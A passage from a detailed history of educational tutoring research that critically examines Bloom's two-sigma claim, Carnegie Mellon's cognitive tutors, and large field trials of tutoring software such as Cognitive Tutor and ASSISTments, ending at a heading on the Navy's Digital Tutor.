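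By then, plenty of evidence showed that software did not have effects of this size. Chalkbeat's *Why personalized learning advocates like Mark Zuckerberg keep citing a 1984 study* (2018) reported that no study of computer-based personalised learning had come close to two standard deviations. Bror Saxberg, who led learning science at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, acknowledged that Bloom's results were larger than those in other research. He pointed instead to a 2011 review with some results close to one standard deviation, though the review included studies from outside schools.

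The figure also shaped how researchers ranked kinds of tutor. Kulik and Fletcher describe conventional beliefs, summarised by VanLehn, that computer-assisted instruction raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations, intelligent tutoring systems by 1 and human tutors by 2. The 0.3 came from a review of 165 studies, while the 2 came from Bloom's paper, which took it from two dissertations.

### What an outlier does to a forecast

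A forecaster who takes two standard deviations as the human standard will tend to think that computers are further from matching tutors than they are. Walberg's table included computer-assisted instruction, which Bloom left out of his version, and gave it an effect of 0.24 standard deviations. That is 12 per cent of Bloom's figure for tutoring but 60 per cent of Walberg's. The studies behind these numbers used different students and tests, so neither percentage properly measures how close computers had come.

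The same mistake makes the benefits of success look too large. A program that matched a typical human tutor would raise scores on broad tests by perhaps a third of a standard deviation. A forecaster could therefore be right that machines will match tutors but wrong that they will turn average students into top ones.

It would have been safer to start with all 65 studies and then ask what was different about the new programme. Only one of the 65 found a two-sigma effect, which suggests that a given programme has less than a 2 per cent chance of producing one. The chance may be even lower for a large programme judged by a state exam. Nickow and colleagues later reviewed 96 studies of tutoring and found no effect that large. According to Education Next, nobody has replicated the original result. Burke never published his dissertation, and other researchers have cited the journal version of Anania's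 only 77 times, compared with almost 5,000 times for Bloom's paper, which is cited about twice as often as the 1982 review.

Slavin thought the two-sigma challenge could do harm by leading researchers to "belittle true, replicable, and generalizable achievement effects" of 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. He calculated that if schools could reliably raise poorer children's scores by 0.33 standard deviations a year, they would close the usual gap between lower-class and middle-class children in three years.

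### The reply from tutoring researchers

Tutoring researchers now mostly agree that Bloom's figure is wrong as a general estimate, but they say the case for tutoring does not depend on it. Matthew Steinberg of Accelerate, an organisation that funds and studies tutoring programmes, called it "a vast overstatement" in Education Next. He relied instead on the peer-reviewed average of 0.29 standard deviations from Nickow and colleagues, which he equated with about four extra months of learning for a typical elementary pupil. By his figures, smaller classes have an effect of 0.13 to 0.20, summer school 0.08 to 0.09, and a longer school day or year 0.05. Loeb and Robinson, in a recent handbook chapter, *Tutoring*, rank tutoring among the most effective measures in education, citing dozens of studies but not Bloom's.

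The reply is convincing about tutoring in general, but an average of this kind is still too optimistic for a large programme. In *What impacts should we expect from tutoring at scale?*, Kraft, Schueler and Falken estimate that American programmes raise standardised test scores by 0.21 standard deviations when they serve 400 to 999 students and by 0.16 when they serve 1,000 or more. They consider even these effects important for policy. They also say that the earlier reviews of trials were central to persuading governments to pay for tutoring after the pandemic, whereas technologists such as Zuckerberg and Khan invoked Bloom.

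Hess, who writes about education policy, had a similar argument with academics after he publicised von Hippel's criticism. They complained that he was attacking a 40-year-old paper when much better research was available. Hess answered that few people who run schools or build software had read it, while many had heard the two-sigma figure at conferences or from vendors, often without knowing its source. In February 2024 the technology investor Marc Andreessen said on his podcast that one-to-one tutoring "reliably yields" two-sigma results.

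## 1985–2001: cognitive tutors and the claim that they matched human tutors

A year after Bloom published the two-sigma problem, Anderson, Boyle and Reiser (1985) of Carnegie Mellon University wrote in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, a paper in *Science*, that it was "feasible to build computer systems that are as effective as intelligent human tutors". They had built one system for geometry proofs and another for LISP, a programming language much used in artificial intelligence at the time. These were the first cognitive tutors, intelligent tutoring systems designed around a psychological theory of how people learn skills.

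### What the 1985 claim rested on

The group had compared the LISP tutor with human tutors, which the big evaluations of PLATO and TICCIT had not done. *Meta-Evaluation of Four Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Shute, 1991) reports that students finished the same exercises in 11.4 hours with a human tutor, 15.0 hours with the LISP tutor and 26.5 hours on their own. Students in all three conditions then did equally well on tests of LISP.

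Human tutors saved students about 15 hours, and the software saved them about eleven and a half, or three quarters as much. That was remarkable for a first attempt, but the software's students still needed about a third more time than the human tutors' students to reach the same standard. The equal test scores are weak evidence that the software matched human tutors, because students who had worked alone scored just as well.

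In a second trial, a short course at Carnegie Mellon in 1984, all the students attended the same lectures and did the same exercises, but half used the tutor and half used an ordinary LISP programming environment. The students who used the tutor spent 30 per cent less time on the exercises and scored 43 per cent better on the final exam. Matuschak, in published notes on the *Science* paper, calls the trials "very small". They were too small to establish equivalence by any sensible statistical test.

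The group made more modest claims elsewhere. In *Dynamic Student Modelling in an Intelligent Tutor for LISP Programming*, Reiser and colleagues (1985) wrote only that the tutor was more effective than conventional classroom instruction. In *LISP Intelligent Tutoring System*, Corbett and Anderson acknowledged that students were faster with the software than alone, but slower than with a human tutor.

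In *Intelligent tutors*, the computer scientist Baecker lists the 1985 claim among "absurd" predictions about artificial intelligence. That seems too harsh, because the claim was only that such tutors were "feasible to build", and the software had come fairly close to matching human tutors in teaching one programming language, LISP. But the group had very little evidence for extending the claim to tutoring in general.

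### A theory of skill written as rules

Anderson, a psychologist, had published ACT*, a theory of human thinking, in 1983. If the theory described skills correctly, a program built on it should teach them well. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995) recall in *Cognitive Tutors* that they began building tutors mainly to learn how people acquire skills, not to improve schools, though they also had an "ill-defined goal" of making their programs interact with students like private tutors.

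ACT* separates knowing a fact from being able to use it. A student can learn a theorem by reading it, but learns to use it in proofs only by attempting proofs. The theory represents that ability as a large set of production rules, each linking a goal to an action. One rule in the LISP tutor amounts to this:

IF you need the second element of a list, THEN use CAR, and make it your next goal to supply CAR with the tail of the list.

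In LISP, CAR returns the first element of a list. The tail of (a b c) is (b c), whose first element is b, the element the student wanted.

The rules describe how a good student would solve the problem, which may not be the easiest way for a computer to solve it. Earlier researchers had tried building tutors around existing expert programs. One such program, SOPHIE, found faults in a circuit by solving sets of equations. It could recommend an excellent next measurement, but students had to work out for themselves why it was a good choice.

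*Cognitive Modelling and Intelligent Tutoring* (Anderson, Boyle and colleagues, 1986) put the number of rules at about 500 for beginners' LISP and 300 for geometry. At the group's later estimate of ten hours or more per rule, the LISP set would have taken at least 5,000 hours, well over two years of one person's full-time work.

### Model tracing

The tutor uses the rules to follow a student through a problem, a method called model tracing. In one exercise the student writes a program that takes a number such as 8 and returns the list (1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8). The program has to count down, putting each number at the front of the list. Suppose the list is (8) and the next number is 7. The right operator is CONS, which turns 7 and (8) into (7 8), but the student types LIST.

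The tutor has already identified the goal from the student's place in the program. It runs the rules for that goal to get the symbols a good student might type next, which include CONS but not LIST. If the student had typed CONS, the tutor would have moved the cursor on without comment. Because the student typed LIST, the tutor checks it against faulty rules that its designers wrote to reproduce common mistakes. One of these matches, so the tutor explains that LIST would produce (7 (8)), a list inside a list, and suggests trying another operator.

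The first LISP tutor checked every symbol and made students correct each error before continuing, which kept the number of possibilities small enough for a 1980s computer to follow in real time. If an error matched none of the tutor's faulty rules, the tutor could only mark the symbol as wrong. A student who made the same kind of error three times, or two errors that the tutor did not recognise, got the next step with an explanation. When a symbol could belong to more than one correct plan, the student chose the intended plan from a menu.

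The computer did not have to interpret English for any of this, because the designers gave it a ready-made description of each problem and the student answered in LISP. Corbett and colleagues explain that conversational programs such as SCHOLAR get stuck when they cannot interpret a question, whereas a tutor that sets problems can always suggest a next step, even if it could not interpret the student's last one. The group had avoided the problem of dialogue rather than solving it, so students could ask for a hint but could not ask a question in their own words.

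### Knowledge tracing

Model tracing deals with one problem at a time. To decide which problem should come next, a cognitive tutor also estimates the probability that the student knows each rule, and revises the estimate after every attempt to use it. Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, set out the calculation, which the group adapted from a scheme published in 1972 for earlier teaching software. It needs four numbers:

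- p, the current probability that the student knows the rule
- s, the chance of a slip, meaning a wrong answer from a student who knows the rule
- g, the chance of a correct guess from a student who does not
- t, the chance that a student who does not know the rule learns it from one attempt

The tutor first uses Bayes' theorem to work out the probability, q, that the student already knew the rule:

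After a right answer: q = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

After a wrong answer: q = ps ÷ [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

It then allows for learning during the attempt:

new p = q + (1 − q)t

For example, a student might have a 0.4 chance of knowing a rule, a 0.1 chance of slipping if they know it (s), a 0.2 chance of guessing correctly if they don't (g), and a 0.1 chance of learning it at each step (t). After a right answer, the chance that the student already knew the rule (q) is 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the new estimate, which allows for learning, is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775. After a wrong answer, q is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.48), or about 0.077, and the new estimate is about 0.17.

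The tutor keeps setting problems until the estimate for every rule in the section reaches 0.95. With these numbers, three right answers in a row are enough, since the estimate rises to 0.775, then 0.945, then 0.989. A student who gets the first one wrong also needs three right answers after it, so the mistake adds only one problem.

This is mastery learning applied to individual rules, without separate tests. It also has more empirical support than the 80 and 60 per cent thresholds that Suppes had chosen by intuition, because the group fitted the slip, guess and learning rates to records of earlier students. The estimates predicted students' scores on later tests quite accurately. But the model assumes that students never forget a rule they have learned, so a probability of 0.95 is a less reliable guide to what they will know a year later than to what they will know that week.

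Knowledge tracing made self-pacing possible, but the first geometry and algebra tutors did not have self-pacing. For years, public school teachers were unwilling to let students in one class move on at different times.

### Why the LISP tutor worked

A later experiment showed more clearly where the LISP tutor's benefit came from. Corbett and Anderson gave students the same text and exercises with one of four versions of the software. One corrected errors immediately, another marked them but let the student carry on, and a third gave feedback only when asked. The fourth reported only whether a solution worked.

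Students with any of the three versions that gave advice averaged 55 to 58 per cent on the final tests, compared with 43 per cent for students without advice. Students who were corrected immediately finished the exercises in about a third of the time taken by those without advice. But the students without advice had failed to solve a quarter of the exercises. Anderson and colleagues think this was the only reason these students scored lower, so they might have caught up with enough time.

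The group therefore thought that time was the right measure of a tutor. They called effect sizes "virtually meaningless" except for showing which set of students did better, because they depend so heavily on the test and on how much the students differ. This position is reasonable, but their own 1985 comparison had favoured the human tutors on time.

Another result raises doubts about how much a computer needed to behave like a tutor. The group compared students who received explanations of their errors with students who were told only that they had made one. Explanations helped students to fix an error at the first attempt (65 per cent did, against 38 per cent without explanations), but made no difference to what they learned. Students who received explanations scored 90 per cent on a quiz and 76 per cent on the final exam, while the others scored 91 and 80 per cent. In geometry, a researcher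 did eventually get a lasting benefit from explanations, but only after rewriting them by hand to fit specific problems.

### Geometry and algebra in Pittsburgh schools

In 1986–87 the group tested the tutor in a harder setting, high school, by comparing geometry classes with and without it, all taught by the same teacher. After adjusting for previous algebra grades, students who each had a computer scored 14 points higher than those without the tutor on an 80-point written test of proofs, a difference of more than one standard deviation. Some students had to share a computer because there were too few, and they scored only 4 points higher, too small a difference to distinguish from no gain.

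A newer geometry tutor helped students whose teacher had worked closely on the project, but not those of another teacher. The first teacher's students solved just over five proofs out of eight with the tutor and just over three without it. The second teacher's students solved just over three with or without the tutor. Anderson and colleagues admitted that they had only had positive classroom results with teachers who had spent a great deal of time on the project. They later found signs that teachers needed about a year to get used to the software.

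In 1987–88, classes that used the first algebra tutor did no better than classes that did not. The program displayed each calculation as a set of boxes, and the group thought students could not see how to turn these into the line-by-line working that the test required. Some students were also learning the material well enough without help, while others hardly came to class.

### The PAT trial

The group built a tutor for algebra word problems but tested it only in the laboratory. It then worked with the Pittsburgh school district to build another algebra tutor, PAT. Local teachers had written a new algebra course about practical questions, such as which of two firms rents trucks more cheaply, and Carnegie Mellon built PAT to go with it. Students entered the figures in a spreadsheet, wrote the equations and drew the graphs while the tutor traced their work.

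*Intelligent Tutoring Goes To School in the Big City* (Koedinger, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) evaluated the course in three city high schools in 1993–94. About 470 students in 20 classes took the new course and spent roughly 25 of their 180 class periods with PAT. The main comparison group was 120 students in five ordinary algebra classes. There were also 35 students whom the schools had selected for "scholars" classes because they did well. The trial was not randomised, but the PAT students had slightly lower previous grades than the comparison students, so they do not seem to have started with an advantage.

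| Test | New course with PAT | Ordinary algebra | Scholars algebra | Effect size, PAT against ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa algebra aptitude | 52% | 46% | 68% | 0.3 |
| Selected SAT mathematics questions | 32% | 27% | 42% | 0.3 |
| Solving practical problems | 39% | 22% | 38% | 0.7 |
| Translating between words, graphs and equations | 37% | 15% | 12% | 1.2 |

The researchers wrote the last two tests to match the aims of the new course. On average, the PAT students did about one standard deviation better on these, which the group summarised as "100 per cent better". Even so, they got less than 40 per cent of the marks on these tests. On the standardised questions they did only 10 to 15 per cent better, and the difference on the SAT questions was not statistically significant.

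The scholars' results suggest how far the matched tests favoured the new course. These students easily beat everyone else on the Iowa test, yet averaged 12 per cent on translating between words, graphs and equations, slightly below the ordinary classes. They had probably spent little time on this skill. A good part of the 1.2 may therefore come from teaching something the other classes hardly covered. That is a good reason to change a course, but we can learn little about the software from it.

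Koedinger and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested the course and the tutor together. They wanted to find out whether the combination worked before testing its parts separately. Corbett and colleagues answered that earlier tutors had produced gains of one standard deviation without a change in curriculum. That was true of the LISP and geometry tutors, but the 1987–88 algebra tutor had produced no gain.

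Many students were also absent on the test days, so only 287 of the 470 PAT students and 80 of the 120 comparison students took the Iowa test. The most encouraging evidence came from a smaller pilot the year before. Two years later, its students were twice as likely as similar students to be taking academic mathematics.

### SHERLOCK and the promises of 1991

Outside mathematics and programming, the best-known success was SHERLOCK, which the US Air Force commissioned to train electronics technicians. Their job included repairing a test station that checked parts from F-15 fighters. The station seldom broke down, so new technicians had few chances to practise. SHERLOCK simulated 34 faults and let trainees take measurements, swap components and ask for advice.

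In a trial with 32 trainees at two bases, one group spent about 20 hours with SHERLOCK while the other did its normal work. The groups started with similar scores, 56.9 and 53.4. Afterwards the SHERLOCK group averaged 79.0 and the other group 58.9, an effect size of 1.02. Experienced technicians scored 82.2. By one estimate, trainees learned as much in those 20 hours as they would have in nearly four years on the job.

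The figure is less surprising than it sounds, because four years on the job might include very few breakdowns. Only SHERLOCK's trainees could practise on dozens of faults. The trial shows that the simulator and its coaching were valuable together, but nobody gave the same simulated faults to trainees with a human instructor.

Shute, who worked at an Air Force laboratory, reviewed the four systems, including SHERLOCK, for which she could find systematic evaluations. Intelligent tutoring systems were supposed to help people learn faster or better than ordinary teaching did, and to bring most students up to a high standard, so that their results would differ less. She tested the four systems against both promises.

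She concluded that all four systems had fulfilled the first promise. Besides SHERLOCK and the LISP tutor, she looked at Smithtown, a simulated economy in which students discovered the laws of supply and demand. Smithtown's students gained as much in five hours as a conventional class did in eleven. The fourth system taught the programming language Pascal, and its 260 students needed an average of 12 hours for material estimated to take about 35 in a normal course. That estimate was based partly on the word of one of the system's designers, and the study had no comparison group.

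The results fell well short of the second promise. The fastest Pascal student finished in under three hours and the slowest took 29. Final scores ranged from 17 to 97 per cent. Scores in the SHERLOCK group also varied widely.

Shute could calculate effect sizes only for SHERLOCK and Smithtown. Both were about one standard deviation, which she noted fell short of Bloom's two. Smithtown's figure of 0.97 probably overstates its effect. Shute presents it as an improvement over classroom teaching, but in the study that compared Smithtown students with a class, the two groups learned about the same amount. Of the four tutors, she reported a comparison with human tutors only for the LISP tutor.

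### Giving up on imitation

Ten years after the *Science* paper, Anderson and colleagues wrote that they had "totally abandoned" the idea of imitating human tutors. They now thought of a tutor as a place to work on well-chosen problems with help available. Students seemed to agree, as they knew they were dealing with a computer, wanted to get on with the problem and had little patience for long messages. When the group shortened the algebra tutor's messages, students did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

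The paper acknowledges that, until shortly before 1995, the software had played no significant, permanent part in teaching anywhere except Carnegie Mellon. Expensive computers were one reason, but the group mostly blamed its own choices. It had built a geometry tutor for formal proofs just as mathematics educators were moving towards more general reasoning. Teachers could not adapt the programs to their own courses, and nobody had thought much about what students would do after the final test.

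Students in classes that had the tutors liked them. Some skipped other lessons to use the tutors or refused to leave at the end of the period. One student, frustrated by the limited hours for the LISP tutor, swore at a teacher to get a two-day suspension and used the time to finish the course from home over a telephone line. According to the group, this enthusiasm persuaded the Pittsburgh schools more than any test result did.

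Corbett and colleagues extended the criticism to the whole field in 1997. They wrote that intelligent tutoring had made "relatively little impact" on education and training after 25 years. They blamed the cost, but above all the habit of judging programs by how cleverly they interpreted students' answers, which had left few studies of how much students learned.

Diagnosing the misconceptions behind students' mistakes, the source of much of the early excitement, turned out to matter less than researchers had expected. Students' errors were too inconsistent for this kind of diagnosis, and an influential study found that remedial teaching aimed at a particular misconception worked no better than teaching the correct method again. By the late 1990s the group's tutors mostly marked errors without trying to diagnose them. Baker (2016) similarly observed in *Stupid Tutoring Systems, Intelligent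 Humans* that the systems in wide use were still much simpler than the ones researchers had first imagined.

### The claim returns in 2001

Corbett's 2001 paper on solving the two-sigma problem nevertheless returned to the comparison with human tutors. Earlier research had found that individual feedback and mastery learning each raised achievement by about half a standard deviation on average. Corbett measured the effect of both in the programming tutor and concluded that cognitive tutors had closed the gap with human tutors and arguably overtaken them.

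This argument relied on effect sizes, which the group had dismissed six years earlier, and on a figure for human tutors from other experiments. Bloom's students learned probability and cartography at school, while Corbett's learned programming with a university's software. Four years before, Koedinger and colleagues had used the same two-sigma standard and put the best cognitive tutors at one standard deviation, about half that standard. Software would already have appeared better than human tutors if compared with the 0.40 from the 1982 review of tutoring.

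The claim about capability held up best. Within LISP, the tutor could solve every problem it set and follow most of the routes students took. In versions that let students finish a program before checking it, only about 5 per cent of the solutions the rules did not recognise actually worked. But this success was in subjects with strict notation and definite answers. The group considered building a tutor for its own field, cognitive psychology, and decided that the undergraduate course had too many facts and too little reasoning to suit the method.

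The claim that cognitive tutors matched human tutors remained unproven. In the one direct comparison, in 1985, students with computer and human tutors scored equally well, but those with human tutors were clearly faster. None of the school trials of cognitive tutors described here included human tutoring.

Access grew quickly once the group began building tutors around what schools wanted to teach. About 750 students in six Pittsburgh-area high schools used PAT in 1995–96, and by 1999–2000 about 150 schools in 14 states were using the group's mathematics courses. But the number of schools does not measure how much students used the tutors. It was also unclear whether the gains would last in schools without Carnegie Mellon's close attention. The RAND Corporation later tested this in a large randomised trial.

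Computer tutors hardly ever replaced teachers, and the school courses did not aim for that. *Multimedia learning with cognitive tutors* (2026) describes a design in which students spend about 40 per cent of class time on the software, with the teacher helping them, and the rest in lessons the teacher leads. In Pittsburgh the software handled routine difficulties and record-keeping, so teachers could sit with the students who were most stuck. Some of those students probably got more human tutoring than before. Only the programming course at Carnegie Mellon came close to doing without a teacher. Students read the text and worked through the exercises at their own pace, and class meetings were mainly for administration. The group warned that high schools could not run that way, because younger students would get stuck too often and start misbehaving.

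## 2002–2022: large field trials and how much students used the software

By 2000, too many schools were using cognitive tutors for the developers to visit them all. Carnegie Learning, which Carnegie Mellon researchers had founded, was selling the programs across the United States and had many competitors. In the late 1990s, 56 per cent of American elementary teachers said they used software to teach English (Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues, 2007, *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products*).

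The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 affected how researchers tested these products. It required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year and held schools responsible for the results. It also required the US Education Department to run a national study of educational technology with "control groups or control conditions". Outside researchers increasingly ran large randomised trials in ordinary schools and used standardised tests, on which computer tutors had always shown smaller effects.

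### The federal study of reading and mathematics software

Companies submitted 160 products for the national study, and the department chose 16. It favoured products with some evidence of effectiveness, and 12 of the 16 had won or been nominated for awards. According to Dynarski and colleagues, the department recognised that this might make good results more likely, but preferred that to spending the money on products with little or no evidence.

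The trial ran in 2004–05 in 132 poorer-than-average schools. Within each school, the researchers randomly assigned volunteer teachers, 439 in all, to use a product or teach as usual. The companies trained the teachers and provided support. Teachers could stop using a product they disliked, as they could in any school that had bought it. About 9,400 students took tests in both autumn and spring.

| Subject | Average score with software | Average score without | Hours logged per student in the year |
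|---|---|---|---|
| First-grade reading | 50.2 | 49.5 | almost 30 |
| Fourth-grade reading | 42.1 | 41.7 | 7 and 20, for the two products that kept records |
| Sixth-grade mathematics | 52.2 | 50.8 | 17 |
| Algebra | 37.3% correct | 38.1% correct | 15 |

The first three rows use a scale on which the national average is 50 and the standard deviation is about 21, so the differences are roughly 0.03, 0.02 and 0.07 standard deviations. None of the four differences was statistically significant. Licences cost about $100 per student for the reading products and $15 to $18 for the mathematics products.

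Students spent only about a tenth of their lesson time in each subject on the software. Sixth-grade teachers reported 51 hours of use, three times what the software recorded. The teachers may not have been exaggerating, because the software did not record related work away from the screen, and when students worked in a group it counted only the one who had logged in. But a school that relied on its timetable would have greatly overestimated how much each child practised.

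Nearly all the teachers said they would use the products again. Classroom observers saw students working more on their own, while teachers lectured less and helped individuals more. Supporters of computer tutors had promised this kind of classroom since the 1960s, but the study suggests that schools could create it without a visible rise in scores.

The companies could reasonably reply that teachers were still learning to use the products. *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues, 2009) tested whether a year's experience helped, using 115 teachers who continued for a second year with new students. The products did better in the second year in algebra and worse in sixth-grade mathematics, and the change in reading was too small to distinguish from chance. First-graders' average use fell from about 43 hours to 20, without a significant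 change in the effect.

Campuzano and colleagues also reported results for ten individual products. One of them, the fourth-grade reading program LeapTrack, had a significant positive effect of about 0.09 standard deviations. Even if none of the ten had worked, the chance that at least one would appear to help was more than one in five.

Some of the products may still have helped. For Destination Reading, a first-grade program, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.26, which includes both slight harm and a gain that Kraft would call large. The study gives stronger evidence that schools could not expect a substantial gain from well-regarded software in general.

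### Cognitive Tutor at scale

Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, the commercial successor to the program tested in Pittsburgh, was one of the ten. What Works Clearinghouse's *Cognitive Tutor* (2016) reports an effect of −0.23 in that study, but the sample was only 270 students in nine schools, and the result was not statistically significant. An earlier trial in Oklahoma junior high schools found an effect of 0.38, which was also not significant by the Clearinghouse's calculation.

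Only the geometry trial had a clearly negative result. In eight high schools in Baltimore County, each teacher taught one class with Cognitive Tutor Geometry and another with the usual course, and researchers randomly assigned students to the classes. Students who used Cognitive Tutor scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on the district's geometry exam. A poor match between the course and the exam does not easily explain the result, because Carnegie Learning itself judged that the course thoroughly covered 80 per cent of the multiple-choice questions.

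The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, used a $6 million federal grant to run a much larger trial of the algebra course. The trial included about 25,500 students at 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven states. The researchers matched similar schools, then randomly chose which would switch to Cognitive Tutor and which would keep their existing algebra course. Each school took part for two years, with a different group of students each year.

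According to What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026), students in the trial were supposed to spend two days a week on the software and three on group work and lessons from the Cognitive Tutor textbook, and teachers had four days of training. Carnegie Learning gave the schools no more help than it gave ordinary customers, so the trial, unlike the Pittsburgh evaluations, could test whether the course worked without its inventors nearby.

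In the first year, high school students with Cognitive Tutor scored 0.06 standard deviations lower than the comparison group on a 32-question multiple-choice algebra test, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. In the second year they scored 0.21 higher. According to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, that difference would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. Middle schools showed a similar second-year gain, but with fewer students it was not statistically significant.

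The high school gain had a p-value of 0.04, which is significant under the usual limit of 0.05 but not under the limit of 0.025 that the Clearinghouse applied. The Clearinghouse used the stricter limit because the researchers had looked for an effect in two separate years and so had two chances to find one by luck.

Carnegie Learning publicised the trial in a 2013 press release, *Rare Government Study Concludes Curriculum Doubles Student Algebra Gains*. "Doubles" presumably means that the second-year effect, about 0.2 standard deviations, was about as large as the gain high school students normally make on standardised tests in a year. The average effect over both years was 0.08 standard deviations. A school would have some reason to give the second-year effect more weight if it planned to keep the course for a decade, but not if it was likely to change courses again soon.

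Fisher (2013), writing for the Christensen Institute, which promotes new ways of organising schools, called the result flattering. Fisher also warned against drawing general conclusions from a study without asking where a programme does well and why. The trial compared one complete course with another, so it could not separate the effect of the software from the effects of the textbook, group work and training.

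### The puzzle of the second year

Israni, Sales and Pane (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, studied the computer records of 4,460 students in 18 of the high schools that used Cognitive Tutor. The median student spent 33.5 hours on the software in the first year and 23.8 in the second, and the number of problems attempted fell from 309 to 228. This drop makes it harder to believe that the second year went better because teachers had learned to use the software properly.

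Two 45-minute periods a week would come to 54 hours over a 36-week school year. The typical student used the software for about 60 per cent of that intended time in the first year and less than half of it in the second, when the results were better.

Teachers also followed the design less closely in the second year. The software was supposed to keep students on a section until they had demonstrated mastery of the skills, but teachers could override it, and they moved students on early more often that year. They did so to help slow students catch up, to skip work that was too easy, or to cover a topic before the state exam. Schools in Texas switched almost entirely to customised sequences of topics.

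So less practice and less mastery learning went with a larger effect. Israni and colleagues suggest that teachers may have become better at directing use of the software to the students who stood to gain from it. Teachers may also have taught better on the three days a week without computers, which the records do not cover. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has much direct evidence.

Israni and colleagues found that moving a student on early seemed to lower the student's final score, though the size of the effect varied widely between classes. This is evidence against the idea that mastery learning did harm. Earlier analyses of the same trial found larger benefits among students who attempted more sections. But they also suggested that the students most likely to master their sections may have benefited less than others, which fits poorly with the theory behind the software.

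### Homework in Maine and North Carolina

The most consistent good results came from ASSISTments, a free website from Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts that left more of the decisions to teachers. Teachers could set homework from their usual textbooks. Students typed in their answers, learned at once whether they were right, and could get hints on some problems. The next morning the teacher had a grid showing which problems the class had found hard and which wrong answers were common.

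Roschelle, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement*, tested ASSISTments in Maine, where the state gave every seventh-grader a laptop to take home. They paired similar schools and randomly chose one in each pair to start at once, while the other waited two years. Undergraduates spent a summer typing in all the homework problems from the first group's textbooks. Teachers had a practice year, several days of training and visits from a coach. The researchers measured results with the next year's students.

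The final analysis covered 2,850 students in 43 schools. Those with ASSISTments scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on TerraNova, a national standardised test that the developers had not used to shape the program. The effect was 0.29 for students who had started in the lower half and 0.12 for those in the upper half. An earlier four-day experiment with 28 students had found an effect of 0.6 on a test written for that experiment.

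The Maine students averaged 14 hours on the program over the year, less than the 18 to 24 the researchers had expected and less than most of the algebra students in the RAND trial. Their teachers were already setting homework, so ASSISTments did not need its own class time. It made existing practice more useful and gave teachers information they could act on. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the feedback to students and how much from better-informed teachers, because the trial tested both together with the training.

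An effect of 0.18 is also close to the 0.16 to 0.21 that Kraft, Schueler and Falken estimate for large human tutoring programmes in American schools. These are separate trials with different students, so they do not establish parity. But a free homework site that did very little resembling tutoring had an effect roughly as large as that of human tutoring as school districts deliver it.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Promising Long Term Effects of ASSISTments Online Math Homework Support*, repeated the trial in North Carolina, whose students are more representative of the country. They recruited 63 schools and again gave teachers a practice year. In March 2020, during the year the trial was meant to measure, the pandemic closed the schools and the state cancelled the test. Only 43 per cent of the ASSISTments teachers kept using the software remotely, according to the Overdeck Family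 Foundation's *Long-Term Effects of an Online Math Tool on U.S. Adolescents’ Achievement*.

The researchers instead used the next state test, which the students took in eighth grade, a year after the programme ended. Across 5,991 students, those from ASSISTments schools scored 0.10 standard deviations higher. In those schools, 21.5 per cent of students met the state's proficiency standard, compared with 15.8 per cent in the others. Arnold Ventures' *A Replication Randomized Controlled Trial (RCT) of ASSISTments* equates the effect with about 31 per cent of a normal year's progress in mathematics.

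The lasting effect is impressive for an interrupted programme and a delayed, broad test, since most educational gains fade. Part of it may come from continued use, because eighth-grade teachers were free to use ASSISTments. Weaker students benefited most in Maine, but in North Carolina there was marginal evidence that stronger students did.

### The five-percent problem

These trials averaged results over whole classes or schools, including students who barely used the software. Companies often publish studies that report only on students who used a product as much as its makers recommend. Critics call this weakness the five-percent problem, after a 2024 article by Laurence Holt in Education Next. Barshay (2026) explains in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the name comes from a rule of thumb that only about 5 per cent of students use a typical product as directed. The others don't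 log in at home, or sit idly through the class time set aside for it.

The effect of giving a whole school access is an average:

effect of access = (share who reach the recommended use × their gain) + (share who do not × their gain)

Suppose a school gives 1,000 students a program, and 50 of them use it as recommended. The company truthfully reports that these 50 gained 0.30 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. If the other 950 gained nothing, the average effect of access across all 1,000 students is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 standard deviations, which would move an average student up by less than one percentile point.

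The true figure may be even smaller, since regular users tend to be more motivated to begin with. If motivation accounted for 0.20 of their 0.30 gain, the program added 0.10 for them and 0.005 on average across the school.

But light users may gain a little too. If the 950 light users each gained 0.05 standard deviations, they would add 0.0475 to the average, about three times as much as the 50 model users. The total would be about 0.06. A company that wanted to raise scores across a school might do better to make ten minutes of use worthwhile than to add features for enthusiasts. For 5 per cent of students to produce the Maine result on their own, each would have to gain 3.6 standard deviations.

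The share of students counted as users also depends on the threshold the company chooses. Barshay describes a study of Goblins, a language-model tutor that 6,000 middle school students in Arizona could use in 2025–26. Half of them solved at least two problems a week, and these students scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. Only 6 per cent used it for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation. If the program caused the whole difference and no other students benefited, the average effect of giving students access would be about 0.055 standard deviations. The study could not rule out that the regular users scored higher because they were more motivated.

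Vendors answer that low use is the fault of schools, which buy a programme but don't implement it. They argue that a trial in which students barely used the software is therefore a poor test of it. Two findings give this some support. In their review, Kulik and Fletcher set aside four evaluations in which schools had implemented an intelligent tutoring system badly, and found only small effects in them. In the federal study, fourth-grade classes that used the reading software more had larger gains.

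More hours did not reliably bring better results elsewhere. The federal researchers found no link between use and results in first grade, sixth grade or algebra, and the schools in the RAND study did better in the year they used the software less. Even where students who used the software more also gained more, the reason may be that good teachers are more likely to do what the company asks.

Who is to blame for low use also matters little when judging a forecast, because a prediction that software will teach millions of children as well as a tutor depends on ordinary schools getting them to use it. Human tutoring has the same problem, since only 41 per cent of the Chicago students offered it took it up. But a tutor who is waiting for a particular student at a set time can get that student to work in ways that a website can't.

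### The Navy's Digital Tutor

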